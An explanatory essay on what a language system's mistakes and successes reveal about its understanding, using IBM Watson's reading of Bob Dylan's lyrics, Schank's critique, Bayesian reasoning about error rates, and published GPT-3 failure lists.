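# Judging what a language system understands from its outputs: what mistakes show and what they do not

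## What is being judged, and from what evidence

A language system is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, such as a chatbot, a translation program or a question-answering program. Whether such a program understands the words it handles is an old question in artificial intelligence, and people mostly judge by what the program writes. For example, a user concludes that a chatbot understands the law because it explained a point of contract law well, or a critic concludes that a program understands nothing because it missed the point of Bob Dylan's lyrics.

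The *error-analysis argument* is the critic's inference, from a system's mistakes, that the system does not understand what it reads or says. Critic and user both rely on *behavioural evidence*, which is what anyone can learn from a system's outputs without looking at its inner workings. Often they have no other evidence. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out, behavioural tests work on any system. The most informative studies of a model's internals, however, need access to the model itself, which has mostly confined them to small models and narrow tasks.

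Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, separated two easily confused questions: what understanding is, and how anyone could reliably find out that a model has it. Answering either question requires some idea of what kind of thing is being examined.

### How a language model produces text

Most language systems now have at their core a large language model, which is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model's output is a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the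 calculation again, so even a whole essay is produced one token at a time.

Developers set the adjustable numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text, repeatedly changing the numbers so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next. Further training, on examples of instructions and good responses and on human ratings of the model's answers, turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Newer "reasoning" models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

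Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the particular text somebody saw. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. Software that always picks the most likely token will never show the mistake, while software that picks at random according to the probabilities will show it to about one user in ten. Nobody can tell from a screenshot of the mistake whether it is typical.

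It also matters what produced the text. A commercial chatbot combines the model with standing instructions, filters, search tools and sometimes a calculator. If it passes a sum to the calculator, the right answer is evidence about the whole product but provides little evidence about the model's own arithmetic. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, therefore recommend phrasing every such question as "Does S understand T?" and specifying both S and T. S might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with its tools, or the model together with the person prompting it. T might be English grammar, word meanings, or falling objects. The question "Do language models understand language?" does not specify either precisely.

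Older systems were much simpler. A keyword program looks for certain words in the input and returns whatever response a programmer attached to them, or it counts words and reports the most common. Statistical systems estimated which words tend to follow which. The classic kind, the n-gram model, uses only the last few words. A three-word version estimates the probability of "barked" after "the cat" by dividing the number of times "the cat barked" occurs in its text collection by the number of times "the cat" occurs. After "The dog that chased the cat", it cannot use "dog" to favour "barked", because its estimate depends only on the last two words, "the cat".

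Neural networks overtook such methods in translation and text classification by about 2015, according to Keller and Eisenmann, but developers still typically trained each network for a single task on human-labelled examples. The networks of that period read text word by word and kept a running summary of fixed size, so early details got lost. The Transformer, the design behind all modern language models, instead lets each token's calculation draw directly on the other tokens in view. If "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, the numbers that represent "bat" can shift away from the animal meaning.

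Anyone can open a keyword program's code, read the rule and see why it produced a given output. Outputs matter more as evidence about a language model, because no programmer wrote the rules it follows, and knowing every step of the arithmetic has not enabled researchers to predict what such models can do. Some critics argue from the training alone that a system that only learned to predict the next token cannot understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective can give rise to complicated means of meeting it, much as "stay alive" and "reproduce" led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. Their reply means that a description of the training cannot replace evidence about the result, though it does not show that language models understand.

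### Three things people mean by "understanding"

In the *ability* sense, understanding something means being able to give appropriate answers about it in varied cases, including unfamiliar ones. A person who understands a lease can say what happens if the tenant leaves early and what would happen if one clause were different.

In the *inner-model* sense, a system understands something if it has a working internal representation of what the words are about. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives a definition of this kind, in which a system understands a domain if and only if it has a "structure-sensitive mental model" that helps it to predict and compress the data in that domain. Compression here means getting many facts from a little machinery, as a formula does.

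*Conscious comprehension* is the experience of grasping a meaning. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well, but in her mother's view she lacks the experience.

The ability sense and the inner-model sense can rank systems differently, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for a finite list of times. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air friction, so on a particular test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. LOOK-UP must therefore rank higher for anyone who equates understanding with the test score, but anyone who thinks understanding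 depends on inner structure will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance and the table does not.

LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, so if both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. This well-chosen new question reveals, through outputs alone, that the two programs differ inside.

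Tests of a system's answers therefore give direct evidence about understanding in the ability sense, since each answer is a sample of that ability. Testers must still extrapolate, because they want to know how the system would answer questions beyond the four hundred on the test.

The same tests give only indirect evidence of understanding in the inner-model sense. Good answers are some reason to suspect a good inner model, but the suspicion can be wrong. Vafa and colleagues, whose work van Duijn and colleagues describe, trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But its performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid though unlikely detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. More direct evidence has to come from inside the model, for instance from altering an internal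 representation and checking whether the answers change to match. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort what such work might find into three tiers: internal features that connect the many appearances of one thing, learned factual connections that track changes in the world, and compact circuits that replace memorised facts. EQUATION is roughly a hand-built version of the third and highest tier.

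The tests provide very little evidence about conscious comprehension. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, and there is no widely accepted measure of experience to check a test against. Asking the system does not help much, because its training text is full of people describing their inner lives, and it could produce such descriptions whether or not it had an inner life.

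It may be a mistake to ask which of the three is real understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that much criticism of language models assumes "understanding" is one uniform phenomenon, when the word covers many loosely connected ones. These include knowing a language's structure well enough to produce coherent sentences, connecting words with things, and working out what other people intend. People have these abilities to different degrees, and even a native speaker can be helpless in a specialised shop. Sahlgren and Carlsson therefore suggest asking to what extent, and in which way, a model understands.

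That seems right, though a critic can agree that there are many kinds of understanding and still hold that language models lack the kind that matters for the purpose at hand. But the critic can no longer conclude from the absence of one kind that models lack them all.

### Competence, performance and pattern matching

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance for human speakers. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example that a native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but failed to produce it on this occasion.

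*Competence* is what a system is able to do under ideal conditions because of what it has learned. *Performance* is how well it does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the gap with two students. One cheats and passes the exam: good performance, no competence. The other knows the material, panics and fails: competence, but bad performance. The pair is a warning against reading ability straight off a result in either direction. (Whether language models have a competence distinct from their performance is itself in dispute.)

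Someone can pass a test without cheating and still lack the competence it is meant to test. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. Perhaps the tutor reused questions and the student memorised the answers.

*Pattern matching* is a subtler relative of memorising. It means answering from surface features that usually go with the right answer, without tracking the facts that make it right. Ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and the tempting answer is "two", although the man with the Ark was Noah. Early or smaller language models often gave it, Grzankowski and colleagues report, apparently because a biblical figure, animals and an ark together were enough to call up "two". The same shortcut gives the right answer whenever the question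 names Noah. On those questions it is indistinguishable from knowing the story, and a test made up only of them would award full marks. (People fall for the Moses question too.)

A system can partly master a task and still rely partly on guessing likely text. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable. If GPT-4 had fully mastered the code, it would have had no trouble with improbable sentences, but it should almost never have recovered them if it was only guessing likely ones. Later reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

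### The argument from mistakes and its mirror image

The error-analysis argument has three steps:

1. The system made mistake M.
2. Anything that understood would not make M.
3. So the system does not understand.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes two prominent sceptics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, as chronicling "telltale mistakes" that they take to indicate a lack of understanding. As Keller and Eisenmann read them, Shojaee and colleagues concluded from failures on scaled-up logic puzzles that reasoning models do not think.

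If steps 1 and 2 are true, so is the conclusion. Step 1 is a matter of record, and one can check it by running the system again. The dispute is over step 2. It is false as a general rule about mistakes, as the speaker who said "swimmed" and the student who panicked show, but it is close to true for some mistakes. Firestone notes that when English speakers who know no other language fail to follow a sentence in Mandarin, the failure does reflect missing knowledge. Whether step 2 holds therefore depends on which mistake M is and what else could have caused it.

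Keller and Eisenmann give a different reason for rejecting the inference from a failure to the absence of a capacity. They think the inference would be valid if a capacity were something one either has in full or lacks entirely, but they reject it because capacities come in degrees. This concedes too much to the argument, because even an all-or-nothing capacity can sometimes fail to show itself.

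The argument from success has the same shape:

1. The system gave apt answer A.
2. Nothing that lacked understanding would give A.
3. So the system understands.

This argument also depends on step 2, and the cheating student and LOOK-UP are counterexamples to that step as a general rule. The step can also hold for people but fail for machines. GPT-4 scored within the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a law graduate does that, examiners infer much about what the graduate knows and can do, because people who score well usually have the knowledge and skills to match. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 has no real-world legal experience, and that its score might not reflect the ability to handle new cases, which the exam tests in humans.

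Step 2 of the argument from mistakes is that understanding guarantees M will not happen, while step 2 of the argument from success is that A guarantees understanding. Both claims can be false of the same system, so its good answers and its mistakes do not simply cancel out. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models apply the competence–performance distinction almost exclusively to successes. They ask whether a good answer came from something other than competence, but seldom ask whether a bad answer came from something other than a lack of competence.

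Step 2 also depends on what "understand" means. If it means having an ability, a mistake is a small gap in that ability, so the argument supports "does not fully understand" much better than "does not understand at all". If it means having an inner model, the argument needs a further premise about how a good inner model would affect answers. If it means conscious comprehension, nobody knows how to support step 2 in either argument, because nobody knows which answers, if any, experience makes possible or which mistakes it prevents.

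A careful critic can weaken the claim that a system that understands would not make mistake M to the claim that it would seldom make M. Grzankowski and colleagues state the argument from failures in this weaker form. They say that when a system fails a task that a capacity should have been enough for, we should lower our confidence that it has the capacity. The argument is then no longer a proof, and how far our confidence should fall depends on how much more often systems that lack understanding make the mistake than systems that have it.

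## A computer's reading of Bob Dylan's lyrics

The critic who faulted a program for missing the point of Bob Dylan's lyrics was real. He was responding to a company that had concluded from the same five words that the program got the point.

### The advertisement

In October 2015 IBM began broadcasting a 30-second television advertisement in which Dylan talks to Watson. Watson was the question-answering system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM had since given the name to a range of text-analysis products. Aleteia's *With artificial intelligence the times they are a changin or are they* (2015) reproduces the dialogue. Watson tells Dylan that it has read all his lyrics to improve its language skills and can read 800 million pages per second. It says his major themes are that "time passes" and "love fades". "That sounds about right," Dylan replies.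 Watson says it has never known love and tries to sing, and Dylan walks out.

IBM said there was a real analysis behind the script. Laurie Friedman, a spokeswoman, said the company's data scientists had applied Watson to 320 Dylan songs, using "personality analysis, tone analyzer, keyword extraction" (Walsh, 2015, *Tangled up in Big Blue*). Dylan has written more than 600 songs, so "all your lyrics" was an exaggeration.

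It is unclear how those tools led to the line in the advertisement. The public versions of IBM's tone and personality tools returned scores for qualities such as cheerfulness or agreeableness, not sentences about themes, so a person probably wrote the line after looking at the output. The advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, had other findings to choose from. Its entry for the Cannes Lions (2016), an advertising award, mentions the finding that Dylan's persona grew more rebellious as he got older. The agency may have preferred "love fades" because it sets up the joke about Watson never having known love. Dylan's agreement is weak evidence that the analysis was right, because he was delivering a line in an advertisement.

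IBM nevertheless wanted viewers to conclude, in effect, that Watson understands because it can sum up Dylan. The award entry describes Watson as a "cognitive" system that can understand, reason and learn, and IBM's Ann Rubin told Adweek that the campaign expressed "a point of view that IBM has".

### Schank's reply

Roger Schank had been trying to get computers to understand language since the 1960s and had founded a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981. On 19 November 2015 he attacked the advertisement in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, a post on his blog, Education Outrage. He described "love fades" as the answer of "a dumb computer counting words". Schank remembered the songs from his youth and wrote that nobody from that era would name fading love as Dylan's main theme, because Dylan was a protest singer and part of the anti-war movement.

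Schank also explained how Watson could have gone wrong. A protest song does not have to name what it protests against. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights, so a program that has only the lyrics cannot connect the song with either. He compared Watson to a person in their twenties he had recently spoken to, who had never heard of Dylan and knew little about the 1960s.

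The post runs together three claims:

- Watson's answer was wrong.
- It was wrong because Watson lacked the context of the songs.
- A system that counts words cannot understand language.

The claims that Watson misread Dylan, that missing context explains the mistake, and that counting words never amounts to understanding need different evidence. If Watson's answer was right, there is no mistake to explain, but it could still be true that counting words never amounts to understanding. People who retold the story tended to make these claims together. In Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"*, the economist Gary Smith, a friend of Schank's, explained that Watson does not know what any of the individual words mean "and so it comes up with silly things". Smith also conceded that people can argue about what "The Times They Are a-Changin'" means, which makes it harder to be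 sure that Watson's summary was silly.

### Were the themes wrong?

Schank cited Dylan's reputation as evidence that the answer was wrong, and he described that reputation correctly. *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue* (Vanian, 2015), *Fortune* magazine's article on the advertisement, introduced Dylan as a songwriter whose anti-establishment lyrics had rallied a generation. But the subject a songwriter is famous for may not be the one he writes about most.

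Tony Attwood, who edits the fan site Untold Dylan, assigned each of Dylan's compositions up to 1979 to a single topic. His *How Dylan's lyrics evolved through the 1960s and 1970s* lists 62 songs about love and desire (its opening line has 68), 48 about lost love and 21 about protest. He agrees with Schank that few people, if asked, would name love first as Dylan's main topic. Love songs still outnumber protest songs without the 1970s, when Dylan wrote only one of the protest songs. Attwood counts 31 songs about love, 30 about lost love and 20 about protest in the 1950s and 1960s.

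By this count, "love fades" describes more of Dylan's songs than "protest" does. But Attwood has no category for the passing of time, so his totals are not direct evidence about the other half of Watson's answer. He calls his categories crude and expects other people to sort the songs differently. He gives each song only one topic, which forces some arbitrary choices, since a song about a lover who goes off to war has to go under either love or war. He also counts every song equally, including those Dylan improvised with his band in a basement with no idea that anyone would keep them. Someone interested in Dylan's influence could reasonably object that "The Times They Are a-Changin'" should count for more than those.

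Glenn Hughes's essay *Mystery and Politics* looks for themes that run from Dylan's early songs to his late ones. Hughes names injustice, human frailty, personal freedom, corruption, the inevitability of change, mortality and final judgment. He adds that the list is long, but love is not among the themes he names. An examiner who marked Watson's answer against these themes would accept "time passes" and question "love fades". Using Attwood's count would roughly reverse those marks. Markhorst, another writer on Attwood's site, thought the whole answer was about right and joked that Watson could have got it from "Don't Think Twice, It's All Right" alone. Open Culture's *Bob Dylan Appears in Second TV Ad Ever* (2015) remarked sarcastically that such a conclusion had surely never dawned on Dylan's fans. It was criticizing the answer as obvious, which is hard to reconcile with Schank's complaint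 that the answer was false.

A later computer analysis partly supports each side. In *On Bob Dylan*, Garg (2025) used o3-mini-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, to analyse the lyrics of Dylan's studio albums from 1962 to 2012. The model received each song's title, album, year and lyrics, and listed pairs of concepts that the song connects. From a line asking Mr. Tambourine Man to play a song, for example, it extracted the pair "Mr. Tambourine Man → song". It extracted roughly 9,000 pairs and labelled 5,646 of them metaphorical and 3,306 literal. Garg then had the model sort the more common concepts into nine themes. For instance, it put "war", "justice" and "civil rights" under protest, and "clock", "future" and "impermanence" under time. Garg measured a theme's prevalence in a given year as the percentage of that year's pairs that contained one of the theme's concepts.

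The theme of protest peaked in the early to mid 1960s and then declined steeply. "Love" was one of the most connected concepts in the songs of 1962 to 1986. In a later *Aeon* essay about the work, quoted by Jacobs (2025), Garg identifies time as the one theme that rises steadily over Dylan's whole career. Schank's description therefore fits the Dylan of about 1963, while "time passes" seems to fit the later albums increasingly well. IBM's spokeswoman did not specify which 320 songs Watson analysed, and these results suggest that the choice could have changed the answer.

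Garg's study is not an independent check on the critics. The model knew the title and year of every song, and its training text almost certainly included a lot of writing about Dylan. If it finds protest in a song from 1963, it may have inferred this from the lyrics, or it may be repeating what thousands of articles say about Dylan's work that year. Garg acknowledges that the method relies on the model's interpretations. Hiding the titles and dates would help a little, but a model could still recognise famous lyrics. It would be more informative to use new protest songs, written for the test, that leave the target of the protest unnamed.

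The first step of the error-analysis argument is that the system made mistake M. Watson's answer is on record, but whether it was a mistake depends on what "major themes" means. The phrase could cover every song or only the well-known ones, a song could have one theme or several, and a theme could be what a song describes or the point its listeners took from it. Schank and Attwood disagree largely because they would interpret the phrase differently, and neither has made an error the other could point out.

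A critic who wants to call an interpretation an error should therefore set the standard before seeing the answer. The critic could ask a dozen people who know the songs well to write down the main themes separately, and count an answer as wrong only if it falls clearly outside the range of theirs. That range would be wide for Dylan, so the test would rule out the claim that he wrote mainly about deep-sea fishing, but probably not "time passes and love fades". Starting with the answer is risky. Attwood observes that books about Dylan often begin with a claim about his main theme and then find songs to support it, and this works for practically any theme.

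### Missing context

If Watson's answer was defensible, Schank did not need missing context to explain it. But he was right that Watson's tools lacked context, and journalists had found much clearer examples that summer. The Tone Analyzer, one of the tools IBM named, rated the tone of a piece of writing and suggested alternative words. Engadget's *Et tu, Watson?* (2015) reported that, given the sentence "I know the times are difficult!", it suggested "arithmetic operation" as an alternative to "times". Smithsonian magazine's *IBM's Tone Analyzer Could Save You From Sending That Awkward Email* reported that it flagged the "missing" in "I'm missing you", from a message by the reporter's husband, as negative. It also rated a stranger's furious email highly for agreeableness, overlooking the words "stupidity" and "idiot". A critic would do better to start from these mistakes than from the Dylan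 line, because nobody is likely to defend them.

However, a reader can lack context and still understand language. The person in their twenties in Schank's comparison, who had never heard of Dylan, might well miss the protest in "The Times They Are a-Changin'", but they understand English, and a few paragraphs about 1963 would correct the mistake. Schank evidently thought that the same history would not have helped Watson, because Watson could not have used it. He may have been correct, but the Dylan answer is not evidence for this, since Watson would have given the same answer whether it could not use the background or did not have it.

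Someone who hears a protest song in "The Times They Are a-Changin'" is relying on what they have read and heard about the period, and Schank wanted a computer to do the same. So it is not cheating in itself for o3-mini to draw on its knowledge of Dylan's career, which complicates the objection to Garg's study. But o3-mini might repeat the usual verdict without using that knowledge to work out what any particular line means, and a list of themes would look the same either way.

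Schank gave one example in which the right response is clear. Suppose someone says they are worried because a friend is buying a lot of sleeping pills. People realise that the friend may be suicidal and suggest going to talk to them. Schank predicted that Watson would not. This is a better test than the Dylan question because hardly anyone would dispute that the speaker is worried about suicide, even though the speaker doesn't mention it.

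Published tests of language models come near Schank's example without using it, and their results are mixed:

- *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, from April 2026, gave GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude short descriptions of people in difficulty. Both models identified the main kind of risk in every case. Their ratings of its severity agreed least with people's ratings when the risk was suicide or self-harm, which the study connects with the difficulty of interpreting indirect disclosures.
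- *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) measured how often a model acknowledged a risk in its first reply. The estimate was 85% when the user disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% when the user disclosed past suicidal thoughts.
- Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions to five chatbots in March 2026, repeating each one 100 times on the consumer website and 100 times through the direct connection that software developers use. On the questions that clinicians had rated high-risk, 80% of the replies through the direct connection gave a substantive answer, compared with 48% on the websites.

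The first of these results suggests that Schank's prediction would probably fail for language models, at least when the model has to name the danger. The other two show why a bad reply would be hard to interpret. A model can recognise a risk and not mention it, so the 27% doesn't measure how often the model recognised the risk. A refusal on one of the websites may come from the company's filters or standing instructions rather than from how the model interpreted the question.

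A good reply to the sleeping-pills example would not prove much either. Worried friends, sleeping pills and suicide must often occur together in a model's training text, so pattern matching could be enough to produce one. Even an old keyword program could do it if a programmer had attached a warning to the words "sleeping pills".

### Counting words

Schank's strongest point was about how Watson worked. Rama Akkiraju, who led the Tone Analyzer team, more or less confirmed it to Smithsonian magazine in 2015. She explained that words such as "difficult" and "blame" generally reflect a negative tone, while "together" and "we" contribute to agreeableness. The tool counted the words in each category and calculated a score. IBM's personality tool was similar. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019) reports that until December 2016 it combined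 machine-learning models, which IBM did not specify, with LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories for counting. The Tone Analyzer began to analyze whole sentences only with an upgrade in February 2016, four months after the advertisement, according to Engadget's *IBM's Watson can sense sadness in your writing* (2016).

Counting words alone cannot be enough to understand a sentence. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain exactly the same words, so a program that keeps only the counts cannot tell who was bitten, however good its dictionary is. We can therefore rule out a whole class of correct answers without observing a mistake. The main doubt is whether this argument applies to everything IBM used, since the unspecified machine-learning models and the keyword extraction may have done more than count.

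But Schank's argument does not depend on Watson's answer about Dylan. If Watson had replied that Dylan's major themes were war and injustice, Schank could hardly have called that wrong. But a word-counting program could have produced the same answer, and he would have had just as much reason to deny that Watson understood. If a music critic had written that Dylan's songs are about how time passes and love fades, readers might have found this trite, but nobody would have concluded that the critic did not understand English. In both cases the judgement depends on what people know about the source of the answer. That knowledge comes from looking inside a system, or from the people who built it, and is not behavioural evidence.

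Schank might answer that the output showed how Watson worked, because "love fades" is so shallow that only a word counter would come up with it. "Love" and "time" are common words in songs, and a count might well have put them near the top. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" repeats "times" at the end of every verse, and a program that took it for the plural of "time" would have scored the song as being about time. The reason would be bad, since "times" there means the age people live in, but the song really is about things changing as time passes. Watson could therefore have been right by luck about the very song that Schank used against it. However, Attwood came to a similar view of how much Dylan writes about lost love by going through the songs one at a time. Since both methods can lead to the same answer, the answer is weak evidence about which one produced it.

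Schank's point about word counting also does not apply to current systems. He wrote that counting words is what machine learning is "really all about", which was a fair description of much commercial text analysis in 2015. A modern language model takes the order and surroundings of words into account, so its design does not force it to treat "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" alike. It may still fail to understand either sentence, but a critic would need other evidence to show that.

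## What single mistakes and lists of mistakes can show

Schank and Attwood could not have agreed that Watson's answer about Dylan was a mistake. When everyone agrees that an answer is wrong, we can work out how strongly it counts against understanding by assuming some error rates.

### What one error is worth

Suppose a system that understands a subject gets a certain kind of question wrong 5% of the time, and a system that does not understand it gets such questions wrong 50% of the time. A tester chooses one of these questions in advance, asks it and gets a wrong answer. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here it is 50% divided by 5%, or 10, so the wrong answer is ten times as probable if the system does not understand the subject as it is if the system does.

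The tester updates a belief by multiplying the odds from before the test by the ratio. If the tester thought the system equally likely to understand or not, the odds were 1 to 1 before the test and are 10 to 1 against understanding after it. The probability that the system understands is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. The same figure comes from counting 200 systems, half of which understand. Five of the 100 that understand get the question wrong, and so do 50 of the 100 that don't. Only five of the 55 systems that got it wrong understand.

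A tester who was 90% sure beforehand that the system understands would be about 47% sure after seeing the same mistake. So two people can reason correctly about the same mistake and still disagree about whether the system understands.

A right answer would have changed the tester's estimate less. A system that understands is right 95% of the time, and one that doesn't understand is right 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.9, which would raise the probability that the system understands from 50% to about 66%.

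A second error multiplies the odds by ten again only if it is independent evidence. Ten independent errors would be conclusive, but errors on ten slightly reworded versions of one question are weaker evidence, because whatever caused the first error will probably cause the others.

### Reporting only the failures

Now suppose a critic tries 200 prompts (a prompt is the text someone gives a model to answer or continue) and publishes one failure. A system with the 5% error rate has only about a 1 in 28,500 chance of getting all 200 right (0.95^200), so it will almost certainly fail at least once, as will a system with the 50% error rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore practically 1, and a reader who started at even odds should stay there, even if the published failure is identical to the one that lowered our first tester's estimate to 9%.

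A system that understands should fail about 10 of the 200 prompts, and one that doesn't should fail about 100. A critic who found 12 failures and didn't report the 188 successes would be withholding strong evidence that the system understands.

Admirers can be just as selective. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who ran Google's AI group in Seattle, published impressive conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA. Gelman (2022), in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, suspected that the conversations reflected special training and heavy editing. He had twice asked Google for unedited output and received no reply.

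Davis, one of the two sceptics mentioned earlier, has been more open about his selection than most people on either side. He described one batch of results, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", though he thought not drastically, and mentioned about ten right answers that he had left out. (GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.)

A short list can be good evidence if it is complete. In *Tests of Awkward Questions* (2023), Davis gave a later version of GPT-3 six stories, none of which was meant to contain an awkward question. The model classified five of them as containing one. Michal Kosinski had claimed that the model makes this kind of mistake 20% of the time. Davis calculated that at that rate, the chance of five or more mistakes in six stories was less than 0.002. He inferred that his stories must differ in some systematic way from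 Kosinski's, a modest conclusion that six stories were enough to support.

One hand-picked failure can also be enough to refute the claim that a system never fails. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot give medical advice unsupervised should care about a single dangerous answer, however many prompts it took to find. But this concerns reliability, and a system can understand a subject and still be too unreliable for a particular job.

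### Partial understanding

The calculation so far assumed that a system either understands or doesn't. If understanding comes in degrees, there are many possible error rates. For example, suppose the error rate is 5% for good understanding, 20% for patchy understanding and 50% for hardly any, and the tester starts by thinking the three levels equally likely. After one error on a question chosen in advance, their probabilities are about 7%, 27% and 67%. The error has made good understanding much less likely, but patchy understanding only slightly less likely.

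Understanding can also differ by subject. A mistake about mixing drinks is evidence about a system's grasp of contract law only to the extent that systems that are bad at one tend to be bad at the other. We assume a strong connection in people, because an adult who thinks grape juice is deadly is probably confused about other things too. It is less clear that we should assume this of a model whose training text covers subjects very unevenly. To show a general lack of understanding, a critic therefore needs failures from several subjects and an account of how they were found.

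### Three published lists

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), published in *The Atlantic*, the cognitive scientist and translator Douglas Hofstadter tested Google's translation program. One of his tests, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), was a remark about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so both cars become "sa voiture" and the contrast is lost. A translator who pictures the couple will notice this and add something to distinguish the owners. Hofstadter made up this sentence to be simple for people. He also picked a short passage from a book by the Chinese writer Yang Jiang, which *South Study Walking* reprints with Hofstadter's translation. The article's conclusion, given in its subtitle, was that Google Translate was "a long way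 from real understanding".

The Chinese passage is weak evidence that Google Translate doesn't understand what it translates. *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a reply on the linguistics blog Language Log, complained that Hofstadter was criticizing the program for not translating as well as he does. Plenty of people who understand a literary passage would translate it badly, so a system that doesn't understand the passage isn't much more likely to translate it badly than one that does. The sentence about the cars is a better test, because few people fluent in both languages would miss the problem.

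In August 2020 Marcus and Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They had given GPT-3 the openings of short stories and let it continue them. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers and remembers that he has a clean, stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had him wear it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "has only the dimmest sense of what those words mean" and is not a reliable interpreter of the world.

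The article contained six failures, which involved biology, physical objects, social life, keeping track of things, psychology and non sequiturs. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. They published the complete results separately, as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). The 157 tests used about 80 different prompts, most of which Summers-Stay ran at two settings, one where the software always picked the most probable next token and one where it picked with some randomness. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

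They called these numbers "essentially meaningless", and they were right, because the 45% error rate depends on how they chose the prompts. They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably, without keeping a record. Suppose GPT-3 failed 40 of the 80 remaining prompts and would have handled all the dropped ones. Its error rate over all the prompts they thought of would then be 40% if they had dropped 20, and 5% if they had dropped 720. They probably dropped far fewer than 720, but nobody can now say how many.

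The complete list also shows that at least two of the six printed failures depended on the setting. In the output printed in the article, GPT-3 has someone cut a door in half with a table saw to get a wide table through the doorway. GPT-3's output at the other setting was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded as a success.

Hofstadter wrote about GPT-3 in a June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and his colleague David Bender had invented questions with no sensible answer and put them to GPT-3. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 replied that they typically eat toast and fruit. Asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, it answered October 13, 2017. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it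 had no idea what it was saying, and concluded that there were no concepts behind them. He printed nine exchanges as samples but did not say how many he and Bender had tried.

### Errors too strange to excuse

Hofstadter could reply that the number of questions doesn't matter, because a single bizarre answer outweighs a great many good ones. A sane adult could answer thousands of questions without ever seriously saying that eggs eat toast. He argued that most people only give GPT-3 "easy slow pitches", questions whose answers are already in publicly available text, and so never discover how little lies behind its fluency.

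The arithmetic supports him if such errors are as rare as he thinks. Suppose a system that understands gives an answer this bizarre to one prompt in 10,000, and a system that doesn't understand gives one to every twentieth prompt. If a critic tries 200 prompts and publishes only the worst answer, the first system has a 2% chance of producing anything so strange, and the second is almost certain to. The second is therefore about 50 times as likely to produce such a report, which lowers the probability that the system understands from 50%, say, to about 2%. A selectively reported error can be strong evidence against understanding if it is bizarre enough, though an ordinary error reported this way is almost no evidence.

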